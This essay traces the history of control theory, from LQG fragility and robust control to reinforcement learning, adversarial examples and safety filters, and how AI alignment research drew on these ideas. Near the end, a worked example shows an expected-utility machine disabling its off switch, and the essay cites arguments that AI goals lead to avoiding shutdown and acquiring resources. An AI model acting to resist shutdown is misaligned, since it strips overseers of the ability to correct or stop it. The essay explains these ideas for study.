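With gains of 10, they become 16 + 200(m − 1) and 1 + 100(1 − m). The first is positive if m is above 0.92, and the second if m is below 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the complete test for a polynomial of this kind raises the lower limit to 0.93. The optimal controller therefore fails if the actuator is 7% weaker or 1% stronger than the designer assumed. The upward gain margin is less than 0.1 decibels, while engineers usually ask for 6.

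A numerical example shows how a push only 1% too strong can do so much harm. Suppose m is exactly 1.01, x₁ is 10.1 and x₂ is −10.1, while the filter's estimates are 10 and −11. The estimates add up to −1, so the controller commands a push of 10. The actuator delivers 10.1, which is just enough to hold x₂ where it is. The sensor reads 10.1 and the estimate of x₁ is 10, so the filter corrects both estimates by 10 × 0.1, or 1, which is just enough to hold the wrong estimates where they are. The error of 10.1 therefore stays forever. If the actuator is any stronger, the error grows.

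The gap between the sensor reading and the estimate stays tiny throughout. The filter treats the gap as a disturbance, because its model includes no other cause. If the filter used the true value of m and nothing else changed, the loop would be stable for any m above 0.2. The same would be true if the controller could measure both states directly. The narrow window in this example therefore comes from the filter's reliance on a slightly wrong model, not from the plant or the rule for choosing the push.

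Larger weights make the window narrower still.

| Both weights | Both gains | Weakest actuator the loop tolerates | Strongest actuator the loop tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.915 | 1.04 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.930 | 1.01 |
| 320 | 20 | 0.957 | 1.0025 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

In the last coefficient, an error in m is multiplied by df, the product of the two gains. When the actuator is too strong, the result is subtracted from 1, and the loop becomes unstable if that result exceeds 1. Raising the weights raises both gains, so a smaller error makes the loop unstable. Lowering the weights doesn't help much, because neither gain can fall below 4. Their product is therefore at least 16, and the loop never tolerates an actuator more than one sixteenth too strong.

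A careful designer might well have chosen large weights, because penalizing errors more heavily and expecting rougher disturbances both sound prudent. Doyle remarks that in the "folklore" of the field, people had used such settings to make a loop less sensitive.

The example doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. Its disturbance hits both states identically, which is unusual, and the plant is difficult. Doyle says that stable plants can have the same problem, but he gives no example in the paper. He concludes only that designers who use LQG have to test the margins of each design, as engineers using the older methods always had.

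He also suggests a repair, which is to design the filter for fictitious noise. Suppose the designer assumes that the only disturbance enters at the actuator, in the second equation, and that σ is a million. The filter's gains rise from 10 and 10 to about 47 and 1,046, so it follows the sensor much more closely and relies less on its model. With the same controller gain of 10, the loop now tolerates any actuator strength between 0.27 and 3.14. But it also responds more to sensor noise and is no longer optimal for the actual noise. *History of Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, credits Stein and Athans with developing this idea into a method called loop transfer recovery.

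### Designing for a stated set of errors

Loop transfer recovery repairs a controller after optimisation has made it fragile. Robust control instead starts with a stated range of model error and aims to design a controller that works for every plant within that range. Its main tool, the small-gain condition, came from George Zames and Irwin Sandberg's work on nonlinear systems in the 1960s.

We can treat the actuator's error as a separate part of the loop that multiplies the controller's command by some small amount and adds the result to the push. The rest of the loop responds to this extra push by changing the command. If, at every frequency, the error is at most e times the command and the change in the command is at most M times the extra push, a signal that goes around once comes back at most M × e times as large. When M × e is below 1, the signal dies out and the loop is stable.

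The three versions of Doyle's example illustrate the condition. All of them use the same controller gain of 10.

| Design | M | Error the small-gain condition allows | Actuator strengths the loop really tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states measured | 1.25 | 80% | 0.2 and above |
| Optimal filter | 100 | 1% | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| Filter designed for fictitious noise | 1.37 | 73% | 0.27 to 3.14 |

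An engineer who had calculated M for the optimal filter would have seen the danger. The condition can also be too strict, because it covers any error of a given size, including lags and vibrations that nobody has modelled. It allows the optimal filter an error of only 1% in either direction, although the actuator can safely lose nearly 7%. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, points out that the condition is exact for a suitable set of errors, meaning that if M × e exceeds 1, some error in the set will make the loop unstable.

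Loops with several inputs needed such a test even more, because engineers had been checking them one channel at a time. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a plant with two inputs, in which the second input pushes the first state 50 times as hard as it pushes the second. With simple feedback, the loop stays stable however much an engineer strengthens either channel or both together. But it becomes unstable if slightly more than 8% of the first command leaks into the second channel with its sign reversed. Neither of the usual tests would reveal this, but a small-gain test that covers leaks between the channels does, because it gives a limit of about 7%.

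In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), Zames used the same idea to design controllers. LQG minimises an average over random noise, so a controller can score well even if it responds violently at a few frequencies where the noise is usually weak. Zames instead minimised the worst amplification at any frequency. Mathematicians call this the H-infinity norm, and the method became H-infinity control. In effect, the designer plays against an opponent who knows the controller and picks the most damaging disturbance.

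Real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, are not aimed at the frequency that would hurt an aircraft most. Doyle concedes that treating noise as an opponent would seem misguided if it didn't let engineers handle noise and model error in the same way. He writes, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything". Designing for the worst case means accepting worse performance in ordinary conditions.

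The general solution of 1984 was hard to calculate. It required solving several Riccati equations of increasing size and often produced very complicated controllers. In 1988 Doyle and Keith Glover announced much simpler formulas, which look a lot like those for LQG. By 1996 Doyle wrote that the distinction between robust and optimal control had effectively disappeared. Control engineers had kept optimisation but changed what they optimised. This took about ten years from Doyle's counterexample, even though the engineers had linear models and a clear idea of what had gone wrong. Other parts of control went through the same upheaval in those years, including adaptive control after the criticisms by Rohrs and his colleagues.

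Robust control's guarantees cover only the set of errors that the designer wrote down. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that every model is good only for a certain range of inputs, and that people seldom state the range, since "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory." They became interested in the subject through the Trident's depth control, where the loop became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit. A linear model that allows for a 10% error in every gain does not account for this kind of failure.

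The theory is also hard to apply to large problems. If a plant has many separate errors, a test that treats them as one can be far too strict, because it allows for combinations that can't occur. In 1982 Doyle proposed a more exact measure, the structured singular value, which keeps the errors separate. Engineers can compute it exactly for up to three errors of a certain kind. In general, though, the calculation is NP-hard, which means that researchers don't expect to find a method that stays fast as the number of errors grows. Testing only the extremes doesn't solve the problem either, because thirty uncertain gains have more than a billion combinations of highest and lowest values, and the dangerous combination may lie in between.

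Nonlinear plants are harder still. Parrilo told his machine learning students that engineers can often analyse a given nonlinear loop, but designing a controller for one is much harder. He explained that people know few ways to prove anything about functions of many variables. Engineers settle for bounds that are easier to compute but may be stricter than necessary.

### A conservation law

The system being controlled sets some limits that no design method can overcome. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, identified one that Stein barely encountered as a student. Stein made it the centre of "Respect the Unstable", a lecture he gave in Florida in December 1989, because he thought powerful design software was hiding it from engineers.

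The law concerns sensitivity, which is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode took the logarithm of the sensitivity, which is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, and added it up over all frequencies. For a stable plant with a stable controller, the total is always zero:

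∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Feedback can therefore only move its harmful effects from one frequency to another. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control engineer to a ditch digger, who has to put the dirt somewhere. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to one cycle a second. If it can spread the dirt evenly between one and ten cycles a second, it amplifies disturbances there by about 29%, but if it has to fit all the dirt between one and two cycles a second, it amplifies them tenfold.

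Stein argues that the dirt can't be spread as thinly as anyone likes over the infinitely many higher frequencies, because even a thin layer requires the loop to respond in a precisely controlled way over the whole range. Real equipment can't do this, since aircraft frames bend, computers sample at a limited rate and actuators have limited power. He calls the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed the available bandwidth, and insists that it depends on the hardware, not the control method.

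For an unstable plant, the total is greater than zero. It equals π times the sum of the rates at which the plant's unstable motions grow, so the harm always outweighs the help. If an unstable motion grows at the rate p and the available bandwidth is Ω, then even a controller that aims only to keep the worst sensitivity as low as possible can't get it below

e^(πp/Ω)

For a person balancing a stick, with Stein's limit of two cycles a second, this formula gives a sensitivity of about 2 for a four-foot stick, 4 for a one-foot stick and more than 7 for a six-inch stick. A sensitivity of 4 means that a 25% error in the loop's response, at the wrong frequency, is enough to make the loop unstable. Stein used this formula to calculate that no controller could give the X-29 its required margin. That experience led him to a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p,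 which lowers the minimum possible sensitivity to about 1.4.

Bode's law also casts doubt on the guarantees of LQR. It says that reducing disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others, yet Kalman's inequality means that LQR feedback amplifies them at none. Both results can be true because Bode's law assumes that the loop's response falls off quickly at high frequencies, while the response of an ideal LQR loop falls off slowly. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the response of every physical system eventually falls off too fast for LQR's margins to be guaranteed. Doyle later called these margins "of no practical value" and the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". That seems a little harsh, because a loop built with fast sensors and actuators can come close to the ideal at the frequencies that matter most, though nobody can know how close without checking the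 real hardware.

### The Gripen and Chernobyl

Stein had another worry about unstable plants. Every actuator has a limit, so a controller can stabilise such a plant only while the error is small. For example, suppose a stick obeys dx/dt = x − u, where x is the error and u is the force from a hand that can push with at most 5. A full push brings the stick back from an error of 4, but from an error of 6 the stick keeps falling whatever the controller does. Margins calculated from the linear model don't account for this, because the model assumes the hand can push with unlimited force.

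The Swedish JAS-39 Gripen was a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29. On 2 February 1989, on one of its first test flights, a prototype crashed while landing, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The control surfaces had a maximum speed, and they fell behind when the controller commanded faster movement. According to Stein, a speed limit reduces the available bandwidth for large movements, so a loop with adequate margins for gentle flying can become unstable in a violent manoeuvre. The engineers redesigned the controller, but another Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. A second redesign succeeded. Bode's law had limited how much the engineers could slow the controller, because a slower controller for an unstable aircraft is necessarily more sensitive.

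The Gripen had three digital control channels and three analog ones in reserve, and press reports that Stein cites suggested that none of them had malfunctioned. Spare channels can outvote one that breaks, but they don't protect against a design mistake they all share, because they will still agree with one another. Stein adds that adaptive controllers make voting difficult too. Each channel adjusts its own parameters from slightly different sensor readings, so healthy channels diverge and begin to look faulty.

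His most dramatic example was the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The reactor was unstable at low power, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Other effects outweighed this one at the full power of 3,200 megawatts, but not at low power, so the rules forbade the operators to keep the reactor running below 700 megawatts. On the night of the accident, an operator neglected to switch on the automatic power control during a changeover, and the power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back up to 200 by pulling out control rods, until only six to eight were left in the reactor instead of the required minimum of 30. They also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down. When they started a planned test, steam began to build up, and the controller drove in all its available rods at full speed, but there were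 too few of them and they moved too slowly. The power rose to an estimated 100 times the normal maximum.

Stein worked from notes of a seminar held in the year of the accident, and he warns that the simplified control interpretation is his own. It leaves out a flaw that investigators later stressed. The rods had graphite ends, so inserting them at first strengthened the reaction they were meant to slow. This flaw makes the operators seem less to blame than in Stein's version and the designers more so, though he already criticised the designers for relying on written rules instead of installing hardware that nobody could switch off.

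Stein estimates that the reactor's power was doubling roughly every 0.4 seconds, making it about as unstable as a ten-foot broomstick, which a person can easily balance. Stein thinks that if the operators had not been able to disable the shutdown circuits, the automatic system would have had time to save the plant, even after they had pulled out most of the rods.

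## 1983 to 2026: Reinforcement learning brings the two fields back into contact

While control engineers were learning to distrust their optimal controllers, some AI researchers took up the same mathematics of optimisation in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Both communities tried their methods on a version of the broomstick problem, in which a cart must keep moving to balance a pole hinged on top of it. Because they used the same problem, their standards are unusually easy to compare.

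### The pole and the cart

In 1964 Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith trained a single artificial neuron to balance such a pole by copying a teacher that showed it which way to push. Four years later, BOXES, a program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers, learned without a teacher, using only how long the pole stayed up.

Larsson's 1993 essay *Adaptation and Learning*, from the control department at Lund, explains how BOXES worked. Michie and Chambers divided the cart's position and the pole's angle into five ranges each, and the two speeds into three each, giving 225 combinations, or boxes. In each box, the program could push left or right with a fixed force. After every fall, it credited each push with the time the pole had stayed up afterwards. On the next run, it chose the direction with the better average in each box. After about 300 runs, the simulated pole often stayed up for 20 to 40 seconds.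 One run lasted an hour of simulated time, but in another experiment the average never rose above 15 seconds.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, added a second learning element, the critic. BOXES received feedback only when the pole fell. The critic learned to predict failure, so the element that chose the pushes received feedback at every step. Larsson compares the results with those of two later programs.

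| Program | Knowledge the designer supplied | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| BOXES, 1968 | The 225 boxes | About 300, for 20 to 40 seconds of balance |
| Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983 | Ready-made boxes | About 100 |
| Anderson's neural networks, 1986 | No boxes | About 10,000, for an average of 140 seconds |
| CART, 1987 | A large amount | 16, for balance without a time limit |

AI researchers judged a learning program by how many trials it needed and how little its designer had to tell it. Larsson, applying a control engineer's standards, judged that BOXES converged slowly and unreliably, and that a conventional adaptive controller would settle after a couple of pole movements. The comparison is a little unfair, because the conventional controller is given the form of the pole's equation and has to find only a few numbers. Larsson partly conceded this when he said that the faster learning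 programs used so much prior knowledge that they defeated the purpose of the experiment. He was more worried about neural networks. Almost none of the known theory of stability applied to them, which left engineers "to use the methods and see what happens".

Neither the number of trials nor the balancing time measures a stability margin. A program could balance its simulated pole for an hour and still fail if the motor were slightly weaker or the measurements slightly late. The trials also ended in falls, which do no damage in a simulation. Jervis and Fallside (1992) tried the 1983 design on a real pendulum in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, and believed they were the first to do so. The controller learned, but they had to set some of its parameters carefully by hand. They concluded that such a controller was limited to small problems that other methods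 would probably handle better.

### Working backwards from the goal

Reinforcement learning and optimal control share the mathematics of dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It solves for a long sequence of decisions one decision at a time. The total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the lowest possible cost from the state it leads to. Anyone who knows that future cost can choose well by looking one step ahead.

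A crude model of a balancing stick has four positions, numbered 0 to 3. At 0 the stick is upright and stays there. At 1 or 2 it leans, and the lean increases by one if the controller waits and decreases by one if it pushes. Each push carries a penalty of 1. At 3 the stick has fallen, which carries a penalty of 10. A controller that considered only the immediate penalty would always wait, because waiting at 1 carries none.

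Dynamic programming works backwards. From position 1, a push costs 1 and finishes the task. From position 2, waiting costs 10, while a push costs 1 and leads to position 1, where the best remaining cost is 1, so the total is 2. Waiting at position 1 has no immediate cost, but it leads to position 2, where the best remaining cost is 2.

| Position | Total cost of waiting now | Total cost of pushing now |
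|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |

This calculation requires the rules for how the stick moves. In 1989 Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning, which fills in the same table from experience alone. The program starts with a guess for every entry. After each action, it moves the entry for that action and the position in which it was taken towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest entry for the new position.

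Suppose all the entries start at zero, the program completely replaces the old entry each time, and it waits whenever the entries are equal. Starting from 1, it waits twice and the stick falls, so it records a cost of 10 for waiting at 2. On the second run it waits, pushes, waits, then pushes twice, and the stick is upright. After the third run all four entries are correct, and from then on it pushes immediately. It has found the best policy without an equation, but it had to let the stick fall to learn that falling has a high cost.

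### "Direct adaptive optimal control"

In June 1991, reinforcement learning researchers presented their case to control engineers at the American Control Conference in Boston. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) first divides control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller has to hold a system at a given level or on a given path. In optimal control, it has to maximize or minimize some quantity, and must find the path itself. For example, an engineer can't specify in advance exactly how a walking robot's legs should move, but can specify that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and not damage itself.

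Adaptive control had mostly dealt with tracking. Its existing methods for optimal control were almost all indirect. They estimated a model of the plant and recalculated the best controls from each new estimate, which took a great deal of computing. Q-learning is direct because it needs no model, and it makes only one small correction per step. It is adaptive because it learns while it operates, and it is optimal control because it looks for the lowest total cost. The title is therefore correct as a statement about the mathematics, and Annaswamy and Fradkov count this connection among the strong ties between the fields that researchers found in the early 1990s.

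Sutton and colleagues call stability the key issue in tracking problems and constrained optimisation the key issue in optimal control. For their walking robot, balance is one item in the objective, so a program that learns from that objective learns about balance when the robot loses it.

Their main guarantee is Watkins's proof that the table's entries converge to the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition, because any method that can solve the problem has to meet it. For a stick, the program must keep pushing the wrong way now and then, although it may do so less and less often. This means choosing probing over caution in the conflict Feldbaum described. The theorem also covers only where the estimates end up after unlimited experience, while a control engineer would want to know how far the stick leans in the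 meantime.

Even that guarantee applied only to programs that kept a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Real problems have too many states for this, so programmers replaced the table with a formula or a neural network. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew how far the proof extended to programs without a table. Soon afterwards, Bradtke also found few convergence results, all for systems with a finite number of states.

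There is a better argument that optimisation ensures stability. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both communities, points out that in the linear quadratic regulator the lowest remaining cost is also a Lyapunov function. It falls at each step by exactly the cost just incurred, so the plant must settle. The toy stick behaves the same way, with a remaining cost of 2, then 1, then 0. But the argument assumes that the controller is already optimal and the model is right, and Doyle's counterexample had shown that such a controller may tolerate very little error in the model.

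Reinforcement learning also usually changes the cost. To keep the mathematics simple, programmers multiply each step's cost by a discount factor below 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.5, the lowest-cost policy for the toy stick is to wait at 1, push at 2, wait at 1 again, and so on forever. Starting from 1, this costs about 0.67, while a single push that finishes the job costs 1. The optimal controller never gets the stick upright, because postponing the last push always lowers the total cost. This happens with any discount factor below about 0.62. Programmers normally choose factors much closer to 1, but Recht (2018) warns in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that such factors can make the methods brittle.

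### Simple tests of complicated methods

By 2018 programs trained by reinforcement learning had beaten the best human players at Go, and researchers hoped to use the same methods for cars and robots. Benjamin Recht, who works on optimisation and machine learning at Berkeley, tested these methods on problems that control engineers already knew how to solve. In his survey, he described the reinforcement learning and control communities as "practically disjoint".

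In one of his tests, a controller pushed a mass along a line, with random noise and runs of ten steps. The simplest model-based method pushed the mass at random, fitted a linear equation to the response and calculated the best controller for that equation. After a single run, the equation was correct to three digits and the controller was nearly optimal. Policy gradient, a popular model-free method that adjusts the controller directly from the rewards, needed thousands of times as much data.

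The other test was a simplified data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. Without cooling, each source heats up by 1% a step and also warms its neighbours. Temperatures across the system then grow by about 2.4% a step, which amounts to 27% over ten steps and about elevenfold over a hundred, so a short trial could easily miss the instability. Recht also penalised cooling heavily, so a controller that mistook a source for a stable one would barely cool it.

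A single source shows how this goes wrong. Its true temperature error grows by a factor of 1.01 a step, and with Recht's costs the best gain is about 0.042. If noisy data lead to an estimate of 0.95, as though the source cooled by itself, the best gain for the estimated model is only 0.009. That gain is calculated correctly for the model, but with it the real source's temperature error still grows by about 0.1% a step.

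In Recht's experiments, the simple model-based method often produced controllers that failed to stabilise the system. He and his colleagues addressed this with a method from robust control. They fitted a rough model, estimated from the data how wrong it might be, and designed one controller to work for every plant within that range. This version produced stable controllers much more often. The model-free methods did far worse, even with ten times as much data. Recht concluded that they "fail to be safe", and that safety matters much more than how much data a method needs.

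Tests on linear systems favour the model-based methods, because the experimenter builds in the assumption that the plant is linear. Recht answers that a method that fails on an easy problem probably has a flaw. That seems a fair warning about safety, but it doesn't settle which method is better for a legged robot whose feet repeatedly hit the ground.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, therefore turned to the field's own benchmarks, in which simulated robots have to run or walk. Most researchers trained neural networks for these tasks. Mania and colleagues used a fixed table of gains, as in the linear quadratic regulator, and improved it by random search. Their program runs the robot twice, once with a small random change added to the gains and once with the same change subtracted. It then moves the gains towards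 the better result, averaged over many such pairs of runs.

This method matched or beat the data efficiency of the leading methods on most of the tasks. Its average reward on the humanoid, the hardest task, was 11,600, the highest anyone had reported. Training the humanoid to an adequate level typically took 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, and used less than a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competing method.

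The scores were poor evidence of good walking. The humanoid earned 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so one that stood still for 1,000 time steps scored nearly 5,000. Other researchers had set the threshold for success at 2,500 or 5,280. Researchers also usually tested a method with fewer than ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, while Mania and colleagues used 100. Their method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the six tasks and 20% on the other. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

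The search had found the highest reward for a particular model, a simulator with its own approximations. A control engineer would recognise this problem. Recht suspected that the benchmarks mainly tested how well a program could exploit those approximations. He thought it much harder to learn on a real plant, where there are no restarts: "In adaptive control, you get one go."

### Small changes to an image

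By then, machine learning researchers had discovered fragility for themselves in image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an accurate classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. Such pictures became known as adversarial examples. In the best-known one, from 2014, a network that had correctly labelled a picture of a panda labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

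The 2014 explanation was that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 100,000 numbers from a picture, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and labels the picture "panda" if the sum is positive. If each number is changed by 0.005 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.016. If each change has the sign that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 5. A test with random noise would miss this weakness. Control engineers had met something similar in plants with several inputs, where each channel passed its test but a small leak between two of them made the loop unstable.

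But a classifier that labels one picture at a time has no feedback loop, so it cannot become unstable in the control engineer's sense. An actuator can also easily be 1% too strong by accident, whereas somebody normally has to construct an adversarial example.

The most common defence was to train the network on the worst small changes the programmer could find. This is the same kind of game against an opponent as in H-infinity control, but when Aleksander Madry and colleagues set it out in 2017, they traced it to robust optimisation and the statistician Abraham Wald. Their network labelled 87% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 46% under their strongest attack. As in robust control, protecting against the worst case reduces ordinary performance somewhat. Unlike a small-gain test, this training doesn't prove that there are no worse changes than the ones found.

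Researchers who wanted proofs came closer to control theory. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated how much each layer of a network could amplify a change and multiplied the results, much as the small-gain condition does around a loop. If three layers each amplify by at most 2, a change of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.08. With fifty layers the limit is about ten trillion, which is too large to be useful. In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas, all with backgrounds in control, calculated tighter limits by treating each neuron as an uncertain component within known bounds, a standard technique of robust control. Some of the methods of proof therefore came directly from control theory, although the most widely used defence had developed largely independently of it.

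### A filter that overrides the controller

For physical machines, control engineers found a way to use a learned controller without proving anything about it. They put a safety filter between the controller and the machine. The filter passes on each command unless it would take the machine out of a set of states that an engineer has proved safe, in which case the filter substitutes the nearest command that keeps the machine in that set. In the 2010s, Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of one such method, the control barrier function.

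The earlier stick with a limited hand shows how it works. Its error x obeys dx/dt = x − u, and the stick is lost once x exceeds 5, the hand's strongest push. Suppose an engineer decides to keep the error at or below 4. The barrier function is the distance still left, 4 − x. The filter allows that distance to shrink, but no faster than in proportion to itself:

dx/dt ≤ 4 − x

The closer the error is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, so it never gets past. Putting in the equation for the stick turns this into a rule about the push:

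u ≥ 2x − 4

A mirror-image rule covers the other side. Now suppose a badly trained controller pushes with only 0.5, whatever the error.

| Error | Smallest push the filter allows | Controller's command | Push the hand makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The filter doesn't change the controller's output until the error reaches 2.25, and then it adds only as much push as needed. The hand can always push hard enough, because the rule never requires more than 4. This proves safety for any controller, including a neural network that nobody understands. The filter doesn't make the controller perform well, however. With this one, the stick ends up leaning just short of the limit forever.

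The proof depends on the equation, so margins matter here too. If the hand is 20% weaker than the engineer assumed, a push of 4 delivers only 3.2, the error passes the limit, and the stick falls. A limit of 2 would have given the learned controller less room but made the system more robust. With the same weak hand, the error would have settled at about 2.7, which is outside the permitted set, but the hand could still have brought the stick back.

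For machines more complicated than the stick, engineers can calculate the largest safe set by reachability analysis, which works backwards from the states they want to avoid. It uses dynamic programming, the same mathematics that reinforcement learning uses to maximize reward. But the calculation grows quickly with the number of variables in the state. If each variable can take 100 values, a pole on a cart, with four variables, has 100 million states, and a drone described by twelve has 10²⁴. Control barrier functions avoid this calculation, but somebody has to find a suitable function and prove that the machine's actuators can always satisfy the constraint it imposes.

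Another approach builds up the safe set from experience. Recht describes a racing controller by Ugo Rosolia, Ashwin Carvalho and Francesco Borrelli that repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. Each plan must end in a state from which the car safely finished an earlier lap. The controller looks for faster routes within that restriction. After a few laps, it drove a radio-controlled car around a track better than a human operator.

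### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most impressive learned controllers still lack such proofs. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in races in Abu Dhabi. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning commanded its motors, with no conventional controller in between. In 2018, Mania and colleagues had written that model-free methods had not yet controlled physical systems outside research demonstrations. A race is a much harder test than a simulator because the air, the motors and the camera are real. But it measures speed on one course, and a mistake breaks only a drone. Winning doesn't show how much weaker a motor could get before the drone became unstable.

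In August 2026, Vernade and colleagues still find two research cultures. Reinforcement learning researchers seek good benchmark scores, often after millions of attempts in a simulator, while control engineers expect a mathematical guarantee for a real system and put stability before optimality. The tutorial's experiment combines methods from both fields to control the Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints and one of the benchmarks that Mania and colleagues had used. A reinforcement learning program handles the high-level task of running, and adaptive controllers make the joints follow the movements it specifies, even when the robot's mechanics change.

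In a demonstration on a simple system of the same kind, the researchers cut the friction coefficient from 10 to 0.1 halfway through. The lower-level adaptive controller quickly changed its gains, and the system kept following its target. A Lyapunov argument of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s supports this part of the design. It assumes that some setting of the gains would give the desired behaviour, and on a digital computer the adaptation steps must also be small enough.

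That guarantee covers only how closely each joint follows its target. The researchers ran the simulator to test whether the targets were sensible and whether a robot whose joints all followed them would stay on its feet.

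## 2000 to 2023: Where AI alignment took its ideas from

The Half-Cheetah's adaptive controllers can make each joint follow its target, but somebody has to choose the targets. The founders of AI alignment worried mostly about that choice. They imagined a machine much better than people at reaching whatever target people gave it, and asked what would happen if the target was slightly wrong.

Alignment researchers usually modeled an advanced AI as an expected-utility agent, an idea from economics and decision theory. Such an agent scores every possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a finished task scores 100, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the machine off first. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90. If disabling the switch takes 1 point off the score, the expected score is 99,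 so the machine disables it, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different goals lead to subgoals such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources.

Much of the early work on AI alignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Its researchers studied how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and whether a machine could prove that an improved version of itself would be safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists three works from outside control engineering among its suggestions for further reading: I. J. Good's 1960s essay on the "ultraintelligent machine", Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a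 global risk and Bostrom's paper on the motives of superintelligent machines.

Stuart Russell, who worked in mainstream AI, came to a similar worry. In their textbook, he and Peter Norvig describe a "standard model" of AI research, in which people give a machine an objective and build it to pursue that objective as well as possible. They think this is probably the wrong model in the long run, because nobody can write down a complete and correct objective for a machine in the real world. For example, a self-driving car whose only objective was safety would never leave the garage. Russell and Norvig say the standard model also prevails in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost function. On this view, control engineers had the same problem as AI researchers, so alignment researchers had no special reason to consult them.

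Some people recommended control theory to readers of LessWrong, the internet forum Yudkowsky had started, where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. One post was titled *What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?* The forum's own entry, *Control Theory*, by PotatoDumplings, PeerInfinity and others, uses the example of a cruise control, which holds a car's speed without any information about the wind, the car's weight or the slope. But much of the interest was in psychology. William Powers had written a book explaining human behaviour as a hierarchy of feedback loops, and *Book Review* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes his account as most convincing for low-level functions such as muscle tension. Asking whether a mind consists of feedback loops doesn't naturally lead to stability margins, which measure how much error a loop can tolerate.

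One argument from these discussions did bear on AI safety, though it relied on a contrast that is weaker than it looks. The argument was that a simple controller pushes in proportion to the error and stops when the error is gone, whereas a maximiser keeps looking for further improvement, however extreme the means. But the linear quadratic regulator also pushes in proportion to the error, because that rule minimises a cost function. A regulator is mild because it has a simple cost function, few actuators and a small model of the world, and a more capable machine might have none of these limits.

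### Four research agendas

Alignment researchers have published what they think the field should work on, so it's possible to check how far they neglected control theory. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) expanded on an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls that list "a commonly cited taxonomy". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered a revised and longer list. Google DeepMind published its plan for AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

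| Agenda | Ideas from control | Feedback loops | Margins | Adaptation during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Adaptive control is "highly relevant" but has the same difficulties as AI | Not discussed | Not discussed | Nobody knows how to verify machines that modify themselves |
| Amodei and colleagues | H-infinity control and reachability analysis, in passing | One cause of misbehaviour among several | Not discussed | Exploration can do irreversible harm |
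| Hendrycks and colleagues | None in the main text | Stock market crashes and recommender systems | Not discussed | Systems should adapt faster |
| Shah and colleagues | Shields that keep a machine within safe limits | AI that speeds up AI research | "Safety buffers" before dangerous capabilities | Further training after release is a possible safeguard |

Alignment researchers did cite some control theory. Russell and colleagues cite a textbook on adaptive control, though they also cite at least six reports from MIRI. Amodei and colleagues cite a book on H-infinity control. They also suggest a first experiment in which a program would learn to balance a pole on a cart while seeing its reward in only 10% of the trials, to test whether it would still learn nearly as quickly. As in the 1980s, the experiment would measure the speed of learning rather than a stability margin.

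### Robustness

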